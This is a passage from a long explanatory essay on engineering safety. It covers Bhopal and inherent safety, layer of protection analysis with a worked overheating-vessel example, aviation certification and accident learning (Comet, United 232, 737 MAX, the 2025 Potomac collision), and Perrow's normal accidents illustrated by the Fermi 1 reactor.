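Cheap solutions to everyday problems had also made it more likely that water would reach the MIC, though none of them looked like the removal of a safety layer. *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) reconstructs the sequence. Union Carbide's standards called for stainless steel, but to save money the Bhopal plant had vent pipes of ordinary carbon steel, which rusts. This was acceptable as long as a constant flow of nitrogen kept moist air out of the pipes. When the pumps that moved MIC out of the tanks proved unreliable, operators began to push the liquid out with nitrogen pressure instead. To build up the pressure they had to close the vent valve, which stopped the flow of nitrogen through the pipes. The pipes rusted, and the rust turned MIC vapour into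 a solid that clogged them. Workers flushed the pipes with water to clear the blockages, even though water had to be kept away from the tanks.

Accounts differ on whether the layers would have been adequate had they all been working. Union Carbide's investigators, as summarised in the Loss Prevention Bulletin, blamed the gradual degradation of well-designed safety measures. According to the French Ministry, the scrubber was too small to cope even if it had been working properly. Macleod thinks a working flare could have greatly reduced the harm, and that working refrigeration and thermometers might have given operators time to prevent the release. The evidence supports both explanations, since some layers were out of order and others could not have handled a release this large.

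Kletz's explanation applies in either case. MIC was an intermediate that the plant made in one step and used up in the next, and storing it between the two was convenient but not essential. Kletz argued, in a passage quoted in Chemical Processing's *Trevor Kletz and Inherent Safety*, that if the plant had used the MIC as it was made, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe. Without the tank, there would also have been no tank to maintain, whereas a ninth layer, such as a second scrubber, would have needed the same staff and maintenance budget as the first and would probably have been in a similar state by December.

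The company could have reduced the danger even without redesigning the plant. It had stopped producing MIC in late October, but left the 41 tonnes in the tank for six weeks while the tank's protections were out of service. On 16 December, after the disaster, the authorities restarted the Sevin unit to use up the MIC still in the other tanks, and had used it all by 22 December.

Using MIC as soon as it was made would not have made the plant safe. The process also needed phosgene, another poisonous gas, and a phosgene leak had killed a worker in 1981. Combining the same raw materials in a different order would have produced a less toxic intermediate than MIC, but this way of making Sevin cost more. In response to the accident, many other companies reduced or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates within a year.

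### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers cannot remove every hazard. Hendershot gives the example of petrol, which is useful because it burns, so no refinery can eliminate the risk of fire. For such hazards, engineers need to know how many layers of protection are enough, a question that the nuclear literature on defence in depth had largely left open. At the Flixborough inquiry, V. C. Marshall, the safety adviser to the workers' union, argued that since nobody can eliminate all hazards, resources should go to the risks that exceed a specific value. The court of inquiry agreed, but noted that the value depends on what society will tolerate at the time.

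Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) turns this idea into a calculation. It took shape at a 1997 conference of AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), which published a book on the method in 2001, according to AIChE. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A team that has already searched the plant for hazards chooses one scenario, meaning a single cause and a single consequence. For example, a failed temperature control might lead to a burst vessel.
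2. The team judges how severe the consequence would be and finds the highest frequency the company will tolerate for it. The worse the consequence, the lower the target.
3. It estimates how often the cause, called the initiating event, will occur.
4. It lists the existing safeguards, decides which of them qualify as independent protection layers, and gives each of those a probability of failure on demand.
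5. It multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by all of these probabilities. The result is an estimate of how often the accident will happen.
6. If the estimate is above the target, the team changes the process or adds a layer, and calculates again.

Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis* notes that failure probabilities usually have no more than two significant figures, because the method works in orders of magnitude. They can also be written as risk reduction factors, so a layer that fails on one demand in a hundred has a factor of 100.

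In the terms of the nuclear dispute, LOPA is a rationalist method, since the team stops adding layers once the estimate meets the target. The fourth step is therefore critical, because wrongly crediting a safeguard can lead the team to stop too early.

### What earns a layer its credit

CEP's *LOPA* sets three conditions for counting a layer. The layer must be effective, meaning it prevents the consequence when it works as designed. It must be independent of the initiating event and of the components of every other layer. It must also be auditable, so that somebody can check that it is there and works.

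Once the temporary pipe was in place at Flixborough, the safety valves would have failed the first condition, because the pipe was likely to burst before they opened. An auditor at Bhopal in November 1984 would have had to exclude the refrigeration, the temperature alarm and the flare from the count of layers, and probably the scrubber too.

Official lists of these conditions vary, and *Issues In Assuring Human Controls in Layers-of-Defences Strategies* (McLeod, 2016) compares three. British guidance written after the 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot uses much the same three conditions as CEP. IEC 61511, an international standard for the process industries, also requires a layer to be specific to one hazardous event. The CCPS has seven conditions, including control over who can alter the layer and a procedure for managing changes to the plant. Flixborough shows why these two conditions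 matter. Nobody had properly reviewed the temporary pipe, and setting a timer behind a control-room panel to zero could disable an automatic safety system that shut off the air and flushed the reactors with nitrogen.

McLeod also reports that, under IEC 61511, a protection layer should reduce risk at least a hundredfold. A strict reading would exclude an operator who responds to an alarm nine times out of ten. In practice, analysts often credit such an operator with a tenfold reduction, as does the example below.

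The standards matter most when a team decides to add an automatic shutdown system. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts its principles to process plants. The team uses LOPA to work out how reliable the new system has to be, and the standards set out how to specify, build and test it to that level. They divide reliability into bands called safety integrity levels. A level 1 system fails on between one in ten and one in a hundred demands, and a level 2 system on between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. The designers also have to decide how often the plant will test the system, because its failure rate depends on how long a fault can go unnoticed.

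### A vessel that overheats

Suppose a vessel contains a liquid that has to stay hot. A temperature sensor, a controller and a steam valve form a control loop that keeps the liquid at the right temperature. If the loop fails and lets in too much steam, the pressure rises until the vessel bursts.

The loop fails in this way once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Two safeguards stand between this failure and the burst. A high-temperature alarm tells an operator to shut off the steam, and the operator misses it one time in ten. A relief valve then releases the pressure, and it fails one time in a hundred. If all three are independent, the vessel bursts with a frequency of:

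0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

This is once in 10,000 years. If the company will tolerate only one burst in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 per year, the estimate is ten times too high. The team needs another layer with a probability of failure on demand of no more than:

0.00001 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.1

A fairly simple automatic steam shut-off, at the bottom of level 1, would be enough.

Now suppose someone checks the wiring diagram and finds that the alarm takes its reading from the control loop's own sensor. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller keeps adding steam because the vessel appears too cold. The alarm stays silent for the same reason. The alarm is therefore not independent of the initiating event, and under LOPA's rules it gets no credit. Without it, the calculation becomes:

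0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

The estimate is now a hundred times the target, so the new layer can fail on at most one demand in a hundred. That is the boundary between levels 1 and 2, and a cautious team would specify level 2. If nobody had checked the wiring, the company would have installed the weaker shut-off and believed it had met its target. The true frequency would have been once in 10,000 years, ten times higher than the company thought, because the alarm provided no protection.

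Giving the alarm no credit is deliberately strict. The loop can also fail because the steam valve sticks open, in which case the sensor still reads correctly and the alarm can still sound. If half of all loop failures were of this kind, the alarm would fail on 55 per cent of demands, and the shut-off would need to fail on no more than about one demand in 55. The simple rule requires somewhat more protection than that, but the team does not need to know how often each part of the loop fails.

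The team could instead give the alarm its own sensor, which would restore the alarm's credit and bring the requirement back to one in ten. It could also heat the vessel with something that never gets hot enough to burst it, such as hot water. A failed control loop could then no longer cause this accident, so the scenario would need no layers. If the team chooses the automatic shut-off, the shut-off must have its own sensor and valve, or it will lose its credit as the alarm did.

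### Numbers from other plants

Critics of LOPA object that its figures often come from general tables rather than from the plant under study. A relief valve that fails one time in a hundred in clean service may fail far more often in a pipe that clogs. Teams also tend to be optimistic. ISA's *Creating a LOPA Project Report* says some assume certain safeguards can reduce risk far more than they can.

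LOPA's defenders reply that the method is designed to compensate for this. Its estimates are in powers of ten, so they do not need precise data. Safeguards must meet fixed criteria before they count, and AIChE's *Overview of Conditional Modifiers* describes the rules for making and combining the estimates as conservative.

This works for small errors, but errors multiply along with the probabilities. If the frequency of the initiating event and the failure rates of two layers are each underestimated by a factor of three, the final estimate is too low by a factor of 27. Cautious figures in the tables also don't account for a layer that has stopped working. Bhopal's flare was not working in December 1984, so its probability of failure was 1, which no published figure would have reflected. The figures are credible only if the plant inspects and tests each layer it has counted and compares its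 own failure records with the tables.

### Credit for people

Human action is one of the most common layers and one of the hardest to quantify. After Buncefield, *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, examined studies of fuel tanks that might overflow. In every study, assumptions about human performance appeared to dominate some of the estimates. Some companies give no credit to any layer that depends on a person.

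Their caution is understandable. An alarm does nothing by itself, as IChemE points out. Somebody has to take a defined action within a given time, and an operator facing dozens of alarms may not manage it. The same person or team is often responsible for several layers, so one tired shift can make them all fail. Asking a colleague to check the work helps less than people assume, as specialists in human error had recognised by 1983.

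Sometimes the operator has no reason to act. At Bhopal, the tank's pressure was 1.1 bar at 10.20 p.m. and 1.7 bar at 11, after a new shift had taken over at 10.45. The second reading was within the normal range of 1.1 to 2.7 bar, so the operator assumed that all was well. The rapid rise was the warning sign, but the new operator may not have known the earlier reading.

One reply is to calculate the chance of human error, taking into account the time available and the difficulty of the task. McLeod notes that this is common practice, but that researchers question the data behind the numbers and the way analysts use them. McLeod recommends also spelling out what a layer requires someone to notice, decide and do, and asking whether that is realistic.

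McLeod illustrates the problem with an accident at a pig launcher, a chamber for putting inspection devices into a pipeline. A crew was pumping in nitrogen, unaware that a valve to the pipeline was closed. The launcher could withstand 350 pounds per square inch, but its gauge only went up to 100. The needle went past the top of the scale and came to rest at zero, so the crew concluded that no nitrogen was flowing and asked for more. Within two minutes the pressure burst out. The company could reasonably have expected its workers to stop if they were in doubt, but this crew thought they understood the situation. An analyst who had asked what the crew would see might have noticed the gauge's limited range or the lack of a relief valve.

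A blanket refusal to count human action ignores the accidents that people prevent. McLeod argues that operations mostly go well because competent staff adapt to circumstances that no procedure anticipated. LOPA has no good way to represent this because it credits only responses specified in advance. The refusal makes the risk estimate more conservative, but it may also lead a company to neglect the training and equipment that help people respond well.

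### Hazards that move

Making a design inherently safer against one hazard can increase another or create a new one. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, give the example of a solvent with a lower boiling point, which can help prevent a runaway reaction but also gives off more flammable vapour. At Bhopal, according to the French file, the company began making the ingredients of Sevin on site as an alternative to bringing them in by road or rail. This moved the risk from transport routes and concentrated it beside a city.

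A plant in Institute, West Virginia, once owned by Union Carbide, shows how hard the choice can be. In August 2008, when Bayer CropScience owned it, a vessel exploded there and killed two workers. A tank holding 6.8 tons of MIC stood about 70 feet away, behind a steel blast shield. The shield and the tank survived, but federal investigators concluded that the tank might have leaked if the vessel had flown towards it. A year later Bayer announced that it would cut its stored MIC by 80 per cent, and in 2011 it gave up making MIC.

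Congress had meanwhile paid for a study of the alternatives, the National Academy of Sciences' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience*. The study found that no option was best on every count. A process without MIC would remove the danger of a toxic cloud, but could yield a less pure product and expose workers to more hazardous dust. Making MIC as a gas and using it at once would also protect the town from a catastrophic release, but would require a major redesign and yield a less pure product. The existing process, with its large stock of MIC, put the neighbours at greater risk but produced less wastewater, which was better for local rivers.

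Kletz claimed that inherently safer designs would be safer on balance, not free of hazards, and described their principles as "aims, not panaceas". Added layers can introduce hazards too, as the Flixborough inquiry warned. At Bhopal the balance was clear, because the harm that 41 tonnes of MIC could do far outweighed anything the company gained by storing it. At Institute, the alternatives traded a small chance of a disaster in the town for more routine harm to workers or rivers. For such cases, the Academy's committee suggested a method from decision theory in which the company, its neighbours and others affected state how much weight each outcome should have before anyone compares the designs.

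## Aviation: tolerate single failures and learn from service

Operators can usually shut down a reactor or a chemical plant when something goes wrong, but pilots have to keep an airliner flying until they reach a runway. Designers cannot remove the main hazards either, because flying requires height, speed and tonnes of fuel. They assume that parts will fail in the air and try to make sure the aeroplane can land anyway. Unlike reactor designers, they can also learn from thousands of nearly identical aircraft that fly every day, so they often discover a flaw through a minor incident before it kills anyone.

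### The Comet and fail-safe structures

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, and on 8 April another broke up near Naples. The two accidents killed 56 people. Investigators at Farnborough, in England, put a Comet fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. The fuselage burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The cause was metal fatigue, in which cracks grow a little each time the metal is loaded. Investigators concluded that the Elba aircraft first failed at an opening for radio aerials in the cabin roof. Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* instead blames the Comet's square windows, whose corners do concentrate stress.

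De Havilland had put a section of cabin through more than 16,000 pressure cycles without trouble. But its engineers had earlier tested the same section's strength at up to twice the normal pressure. This had stretched the metal at the most stressed points and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft in service.

Until then, designers had mostly relied on a "safe life", an estimate of how long a part could last before fatigue made it dangerous. In 1956 American regulators began to accept an alternative, the fail-safe structure, in which several members share each load. If one breaks, the others carry the load until an inspector finds the damage.

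Fail-safe design works only if somebody finds the crack before the backup fails too. In 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter with a fail-safe tail lost half its tailplane on the approach to Lusaka, in Zambia. A spar had cracked through and the backup had carried the load for a while, but routine inspections were not thorough enough to reveal the crack. Since 1978 American rules have required designers to work out how quickly cracks will grow, so that airlines can inspect often enough to catch them.

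### The single-failure rule

Engineers applied the same reasoning to hydraulic, electrical and control systems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, judges most systems on large airliners under the rule 14 CFR 25.1309. The rule's safety criteria date from 1970, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Under the FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), designers must assume that any single part or connection will fail during any one flight, however improbable that is. The failure must not be catastrophic, meaning it must not kill several people or prevent a safe landing.

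The guidance treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. If two pumps draw power from the same supply, for example, the loss of both counts as a single failure, which the aeroplane has to survive.

The FAA lists eleven techniques for meeting the rule. Besides duplicating a system, designers can separate the duplicates, warn the crew of a fault, make parts easy to check, design a system so that its failure does no harm, or leave extra strength for unforeseen conditions. The agency thinks one technique is seldom enough.

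The more harm a failure could do, the rarer it has to be:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | No numerical limit in practice |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | One in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Crew may no longer cope reliably, a few people may die | One in 10 million flight hours |
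| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | One in a billion flight hours, and never from a single failure |

European regulators use nearly the same scheme. The European Union's aviation safety agency included its version in CS-25, its standards for large aeroplanes, when it first issued them in 2003. The FAA's 2024 revision brought the American rule closer to the European one.

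### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure for catastrophic failures from the standards they had written for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. They began with a rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, which the European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, attributes to historical evidence. They estimated that the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Finally, they assumed that an airliner has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, such as the loss of all flight controls, and gave each an equal share:

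0.000001 per hour × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001 per hour

This is one per billion flight hours for each condition. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million hours, and regulators chose a target of one per 10 million to improve on that record. The other accounts differ slightly, in that the target roughly matches the record.

The least well-supported number is the assumed total of 100 catastrophic conditions per aircraft. According to the FAA, the British adopted it because adding up the probabilities of every hazard on Concorde had proved onerous and somewhat impractical. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the probability limit, its systems would cause three times as many accidents as the regulators intended. The FAA adopted the numbers in 1982, mainly out of concern that the growing number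 of critical systems on each aircraft would make accidents more likely.

No manufacturer can test a system for a billion hours, so engineers calculate its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a control needs at least one of two channels, and each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. If the channels are independent, both fail during the same one-hour flight about once in 10 billion flights, which is within the limit. But if they share a power supply that fails once in 10 million hours and stops both channels when it does, the true rate is a hundred times the limit.

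Latent failures cause another difficulty. Suppose a valve fails once in 100,000 hours, and on one aircraft in 10,000 its backup has already failed without anyone noticing. Averaged over the fleet, both are out of action once in a billion hours, which is within the limit. But on an aircraft whose backup has failed, the risk is 10,000 times the limit. The FAA admitted in 2024 that its rules had not prevented it from certifying such an aircraft. The revised rules limit both the probability of the hidden failure and the risk that remains once it is present, and they make the necessary inspections mandatory.

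An applicant can meet the one-in-a-billion figure and still not satisfy the FAA if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency's case for the calculation also rests partly on experience. It has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed with them, and with the fail-safe techniques, have proved acceptably safe in service.

### Learning from accidents and near misses

To learn from service, the industry needs people to admit what went wrong. The international rules on accident investigation, in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, state that the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, and the law bars litigants from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Its investigators still say who made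 which mistake, but these rules keep their findings from deciding who pays damages or goes to prison.

Accidents are too rare for aviation to learn from them alone. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after the crew misunderstood a clearance from the controller. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

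In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the NTSB describes in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report mistakes and close calls. NASA runs the system so that the reporters' names do not reach the FAA, the regulator, which may not use the reports to punish anyone. Specialists read each report and alert the people concerned if the danger is urgent. They also combine accounts of the same event, remove identifying details and add the result to a public database.

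Airlines and the FAA's air traffic organisation later added their own programmes, where managers, union representatives and safety officials review reports together. These programmes protect people who report honest mistakes, but do not cover gross negligence, crime, drug or alcohol abuse, or deliberate falsehood.

The industry also changed how crews work together. In December 1978 a United DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was preoccupied with a landing-gear problem. Other crew members knew that fuel was low but did not get the captain to act. In 1981 United began teaching captains to ask for help and junior crew to speak up. Other airlines adopted this training, now called crew resource management, and hospitals later borrowed it.

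The last part of the method is to change designs gradually. Manufacturers usually develop a new airliner from earlier ones and keep proven materials and layouts for decades, so that lessons from the old aircraft still apply to the new.

### Downer's explanation

John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that this learning, rather than redundancy or calculation, accounts for most of an airliner's extreme reliability. *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), an earlier paper, sets out the reasoning.

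Engineers cannot observe a billion hours of operation in advance, so they test the parts and multiply their failure probabilities, which assumes that the parts fail independently. Confirming that assumption at such low failure rates would take so long that it would be as impractical as testing the whole system.

Downer also raises what philosophers call the problem of relevance. A test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and engineers cannot be sure they have listed all of those ways. When De Havilland tested the Comet for fatigue, for example, nobody realised that the earlier strength test mattered.

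The problem gets worse as the reliability target rises. To show that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers must understand everything likely to happen to it in that time. For each tenfold increase in the target, they must also account for circumstances ten times rarer. At a billion hours, Downer thinks, the analysis almost certainly contains an error. He calls the resulting accidents "rational accidents", because competent people had good reason for the beliefs that turned out to be wrong.

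Yet airliners are roughly as reliable as calculated. Downer attributes this to two habits. The first, "recursive practice", is investigating failures and close calls in service and applying the lessons to the next design. The second, "design stability", is changing designs slowly enough for those lessons to remain relevant. Both require sacrifices from manufacturers, who have to delay or give up attractive new materials and layouts and accept findings that they were at fault.

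If this is right, other industries cannot match aviation's reliability by copying its calculations. Reactors are too few and too varied to supply the same service experience. Concorde, for which regulators first worked out the targets, had the same problem because only 14 entered airline service and their shape and engines were unusual. Harvard Magazine recounts that in 2000 one ran over a strip of titanium on a Paris runway, setting off a chain of failures that killed 113 people.

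The Boeing 787, which introduced large lithium-ion batteries to airliners, is a more direct test. Boeing had calculated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, batteries on two aircraft failed within ten days of each other, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours, a rate at least 200 times what Boeing had predicted. The NTSB later asked the FAA to make sure applicants identify and justify the assumptions, data and methods in their safety assessments of new technology.

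### The case for redundancy and calculation

Downer argues that such doubts about knowledge matter when engineers claim a rate of one failure in a billion hours, because that is a claim to near certainty, which requires the truth. Some historians of engineering think the doubts matter little in practice, and Downer agrees for ordinary machines. He cites Walter Vincenti, who held that engineers care more about usefulness than truth, and Edward Constant, who observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time".

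A stronger objection is that redundancy lets engineers learn from failures without losing aircraft. When one engine fails on a twin-engined airliner, the crew lands on the other and engineers take the broken one apart. Without the second engine, learning the same lesson would mean losing the aircraft and everyone in it. In June 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 near Java. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) uses the incident to show the limits of redundancy, and a fifth engine would indeed have stopped too. But such cases are rare, while failures of a single engine are common and seldom kill anyone.

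Calculation can also help engineers find weaknesses in a design. To draw a fault tree, they have to ask what each part depends on, and this can reveal a shared power supply before anyone flies the aircraft. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls rigorous analysis "vital", but argues that it stops being useful well short of the reliability that airliners need.

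Some large design changes have also gone better than Downer's account would suggest. In 1988, the Airbus A320 replaced the mechanical links between the pilots' controls and most of the control surfaces with computers. Several A320s crashed in the early years, but investigators did not attribute those crashes to computer failure. Airbus used several computers of different types, with software from separate teams. It planned this diversity in advance, though it also had experience with electronic controls from earlier aircraft.

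The long-term accident record cannot show whether experience has contributed more to aviation safety than redundancy. In a review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*, Downer calculates that the accident rate of 1929 would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year today. Since then, engineers have duplicated systems, improved calculations and studied failures, often at the same time, and engines, weather radar and air traffic control have also improved. The evidence for Downer's negative claim is good, since the 787's batteries and the Comet's fatigue test both show how wrong an analysis can be. The evidence that experience contributes more than redundancy is weaker, because most of that experience comes from failures that redundancy made survivable.

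### United 232

On 19 July 1989 a disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems, any one of which could move enough of the control surfaces to keep it flying. The systems had separate pumps and fluid, but lines from all three ran through the tail near the engine. Fragments of the disk cut the lines, the fluid drained away, and the pilots could no longer move any control surfaces. A fourth system would have helped very little if its lines had followed the same route.

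In its final report, the NTSB traced the burst to a fatigue crack that had grown from a manufacturing flaw in the titanium, and blamed United's inspection process for missing the crack. The FAA's guidance still exempts bursting engine disks from the numerical part of rule 25.1309. A separate rule requires designers to take precautions to minimise the danger, such as moving vital lines out of the path of fragments. This resembles the IAEA's treatment of a bursting reactor vessel, except that aircraft designers can also limit the damage once the disk has burst.

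The crew steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines, with help from a DC-10 instructor who was travelling as a passenger. They reached the airport at Sioux City, where the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. The captain, Al Haynes, credited crew resource management with making the best use of everyone in the cockpit. But after other pilots tried the landing in a simulator, the NTSB concluded that crews could not be trained to land safely in this condition. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, added a valve to preserve fluid in one system if something damaged the tail.

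The industry had already had a warning from an accident with almost the same mechanism. In 1985 a Japan Airlines 747 lost all four of its hydraulic systems when a pressure bulkhead burst in the tail, and 520 people died. Boeing modified the 747 to prevent a repeat, but the DC-10 was not changed and kept flying with a similar weakness.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, as an update of an aircraft from the 1960s. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To make it handle like the previous model, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could tilt the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted on the reading of only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

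On 29 October 2018 the sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and whenever the pilots trimmed it back up, MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false reading, killing 157.

A single sensor could have this effect because Boeing's engineers had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so this rating removed the need for a second sensor. The engineers chose it because they assumed that pilots would recognise the activation and respond within seconds. Indonesia's final report (2019) found that these assumptions followed industry guidelines but were wrong. Several alarms went off at once in the Lion Air cockpit, and the pilots'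 manual did not mention MCAS.

The assumption about pilots served the same purpose as the credit chemical engineers give an operator for responding to an alarm. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate how often crews make mistakes, but it lets manufacturers count on a crew action that needs no exceptional skill. After the crashes, Congress told the agency to emphasise clear documentation of failures and of the time pilots need to respond to them, and the 2024 guidance includes this emphasis.

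Learning from service failed twice. On the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew on the same aircraft had the same fault and landed safely after switching off the motor that moved the tail. They did not record all the symptoms in the maintenance log, so the engineers did not know how serious the problem was. After the crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond and left the model in service while Boeing changed the software. The second crash followed less than five months after the first. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS, while the NTSB and its French counterpart objected that the Ethiopian report included too little about the crew's actions. In the revised design, MCAS compares both sensors and the pilots can always overpower it.

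Downer attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings. He groups them with a door plug that blew out of another 737 MAX in January 2024, apparently because someone had left out the bolts, and he considers neither a rational accident in his sense. This distinction is reasonable, but it allows him to count successes as evidence for gradual change and explain failures as departures from it. On paper, the MAX was a modest update of one of the most familiar aircraft in the world. Downer concedes that regulators can never perfectly define a "light modification", and the MAX shows how much can depend on that definition, since Boeing added MCAS to keep the aircraft familiar.

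### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter flying south along the Potomac River collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

Several protections should have kept the helicopter and the jet apart. The helicopter's route had a maximum altitude of 200 feet at that point, but a helicopter at that height over the eastern bank would have passed only about 75 feet below an aircraft approaching runway 33. The crew were flying above this limit. According to the NTSB, the Army had not made sure its pilots understood how far off their altimeters could be while still within tolerance. One controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a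 helicopter pilot pressed the transmit button for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words.

The controller relied on the helicopter crew to see the jet and avoid it. Their instructor pilot twice reported having it in sight, but the NTSB concluded that the pilot had not positively identified it among the lights. The jet's collision-avoidance system gave a general traffic alert but could not issue an instruction to climb, because designers had disabled such instructions at low altitude. The NTSB's simulations suggest that a newer system, modified to give instructions at lower altitudes, would have cut the risk of collision by more than 90 per cent.

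Evidence of the danger had accumulated for years. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the FAA's data-sharing programme recorded 15,214 occasions near the airport when a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. This was 1.6 per cent of all commercial flights there. Many may have been uneventful, since the radar data do not show when pilots had agreed to keep each other in sight. But on 85 occasions the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. In the 13 months to the end of January 2025, about half of the helicopters that flew the relevant stretch of the route exceeded its altitude limit at least once.

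Pilots and controllers had reported the problem too. In April 2024 an airline pilot reported that, on approach to the airport, a helicopter had been about 300 feet below and the controller had given no warning of it. The pilot suggested better separation. A search of the confidential reporting system found 33 reports of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport since 1988. Controllers had repeatedly raised concerns, but the FAA did not act on their recommendations.

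Part of the explanation is that each organisation had only some of the information. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, and nobody routinely added up the radar data. The Army did not collect flight data from its helicopters to monitor safety, and its battalion had no hazard reports on file about the routes. The airline tracked the collision-avoidance system's instructions to climb or descend, but the system did not issue these below 900 feet, where aircraft approaching runway 33 met the helicopter route. The system did give milder alerts at lower heights, but about half the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record them.

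As a result, a common measure of collision risk made the airport look safer than average. Between February 2020 and February 2025, aircraft near it received 13.9 instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. People used its reporting systems and the records survived, but the measure missed the most dangerous area, and the FAA did not follow its own procedures for reviewing the route.

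The NTSB attributed the collision to the FAA's placement of the helicopter route, the FAA's failure to review the data and act on recommendations, and the air traffic system's reliance on pilots seeing one another. It also cited the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the overloaded control tower and the Army's neglect of altimeter errors. On 14 March 2025, six weeks after the collision, the FAA removed that section of the route from its charts.

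## The critics: added layers can cause failures or hide them

Engineers in all three industries generally expect a well-designed extra layer to make a system safer, but the Flixborough inquiry warned that added complexity might create more dangers than it removed. Critics from sociology, political science and engineering have since developed this worry into theories. They argue that an added layer can cause the accident it was meant to prevent or hide the failure of the layers around it, and that some accidents happen while every part is working as designed.

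### Perrow and the Fermi reactor

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, studied the Three Mile Island accident and blamed the kind of system more than its operators. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that two properties make a system prone to disaster. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains that a system has "interactive complexity" when its parts can affect one another in unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible ways. It has "tight coupling" when it has no slack, so a change in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle in one department rarely spreads to the rest.

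Perrow thought that a system with both properties would eventually have an accident in which several small failures combined in a way nobody had foreseen. He called this a normal accident, meaning that the design makes it inevitable, not that it happens often.

The argument applies to safety devices because they are parts of the system too. A system of ten parts has 45 pairs that might affect each other. An eleventh part adds ten pairs, and if it is a safety device, it is probably close to the most dangerous equipment. Nearly all the new interactions will be harmless, but the designers may overlook one that isn't.

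One of Perrow's examples was Fermi 1, a reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium. According to Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, somebody pointed out late in the design that if the core melted, the fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. The designers added a cone of sloping steel plates to spread the fuel out. They covered the cone with six sheets of zirconium, which has a higher melting point than steel. Each sheet was about a millimetre thick and held by three screws.

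Two of the sheets came loose, and the flowing sodium carried them upwards. On 5 October 1966, as the operators were raising the power, two fuel assemblies overheated because a blockage had cut off about 97 per cent of their coolant. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) reports that nearly 40 per cent of one assembly and about 25 per cent of the other melted. Radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut the reactor down. The NRC's *Fermi* reports no abnormal release to the environment, but the reactor did not restart for three years and nine months.

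The operators took two years to find the probable cause. They identified one loose sheet in January 1968, and *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (Costello, 1968) reported that experiments had "reasonably confirmed" it could have caused the melting. Late that year they drained the vessel and found a second loose sheet, from a part of the cone that they might not have been able to see before. It was broader and flatter than the first, and in a later report in the series, Costello (1969) thought it more likely to have blocked the coolant.

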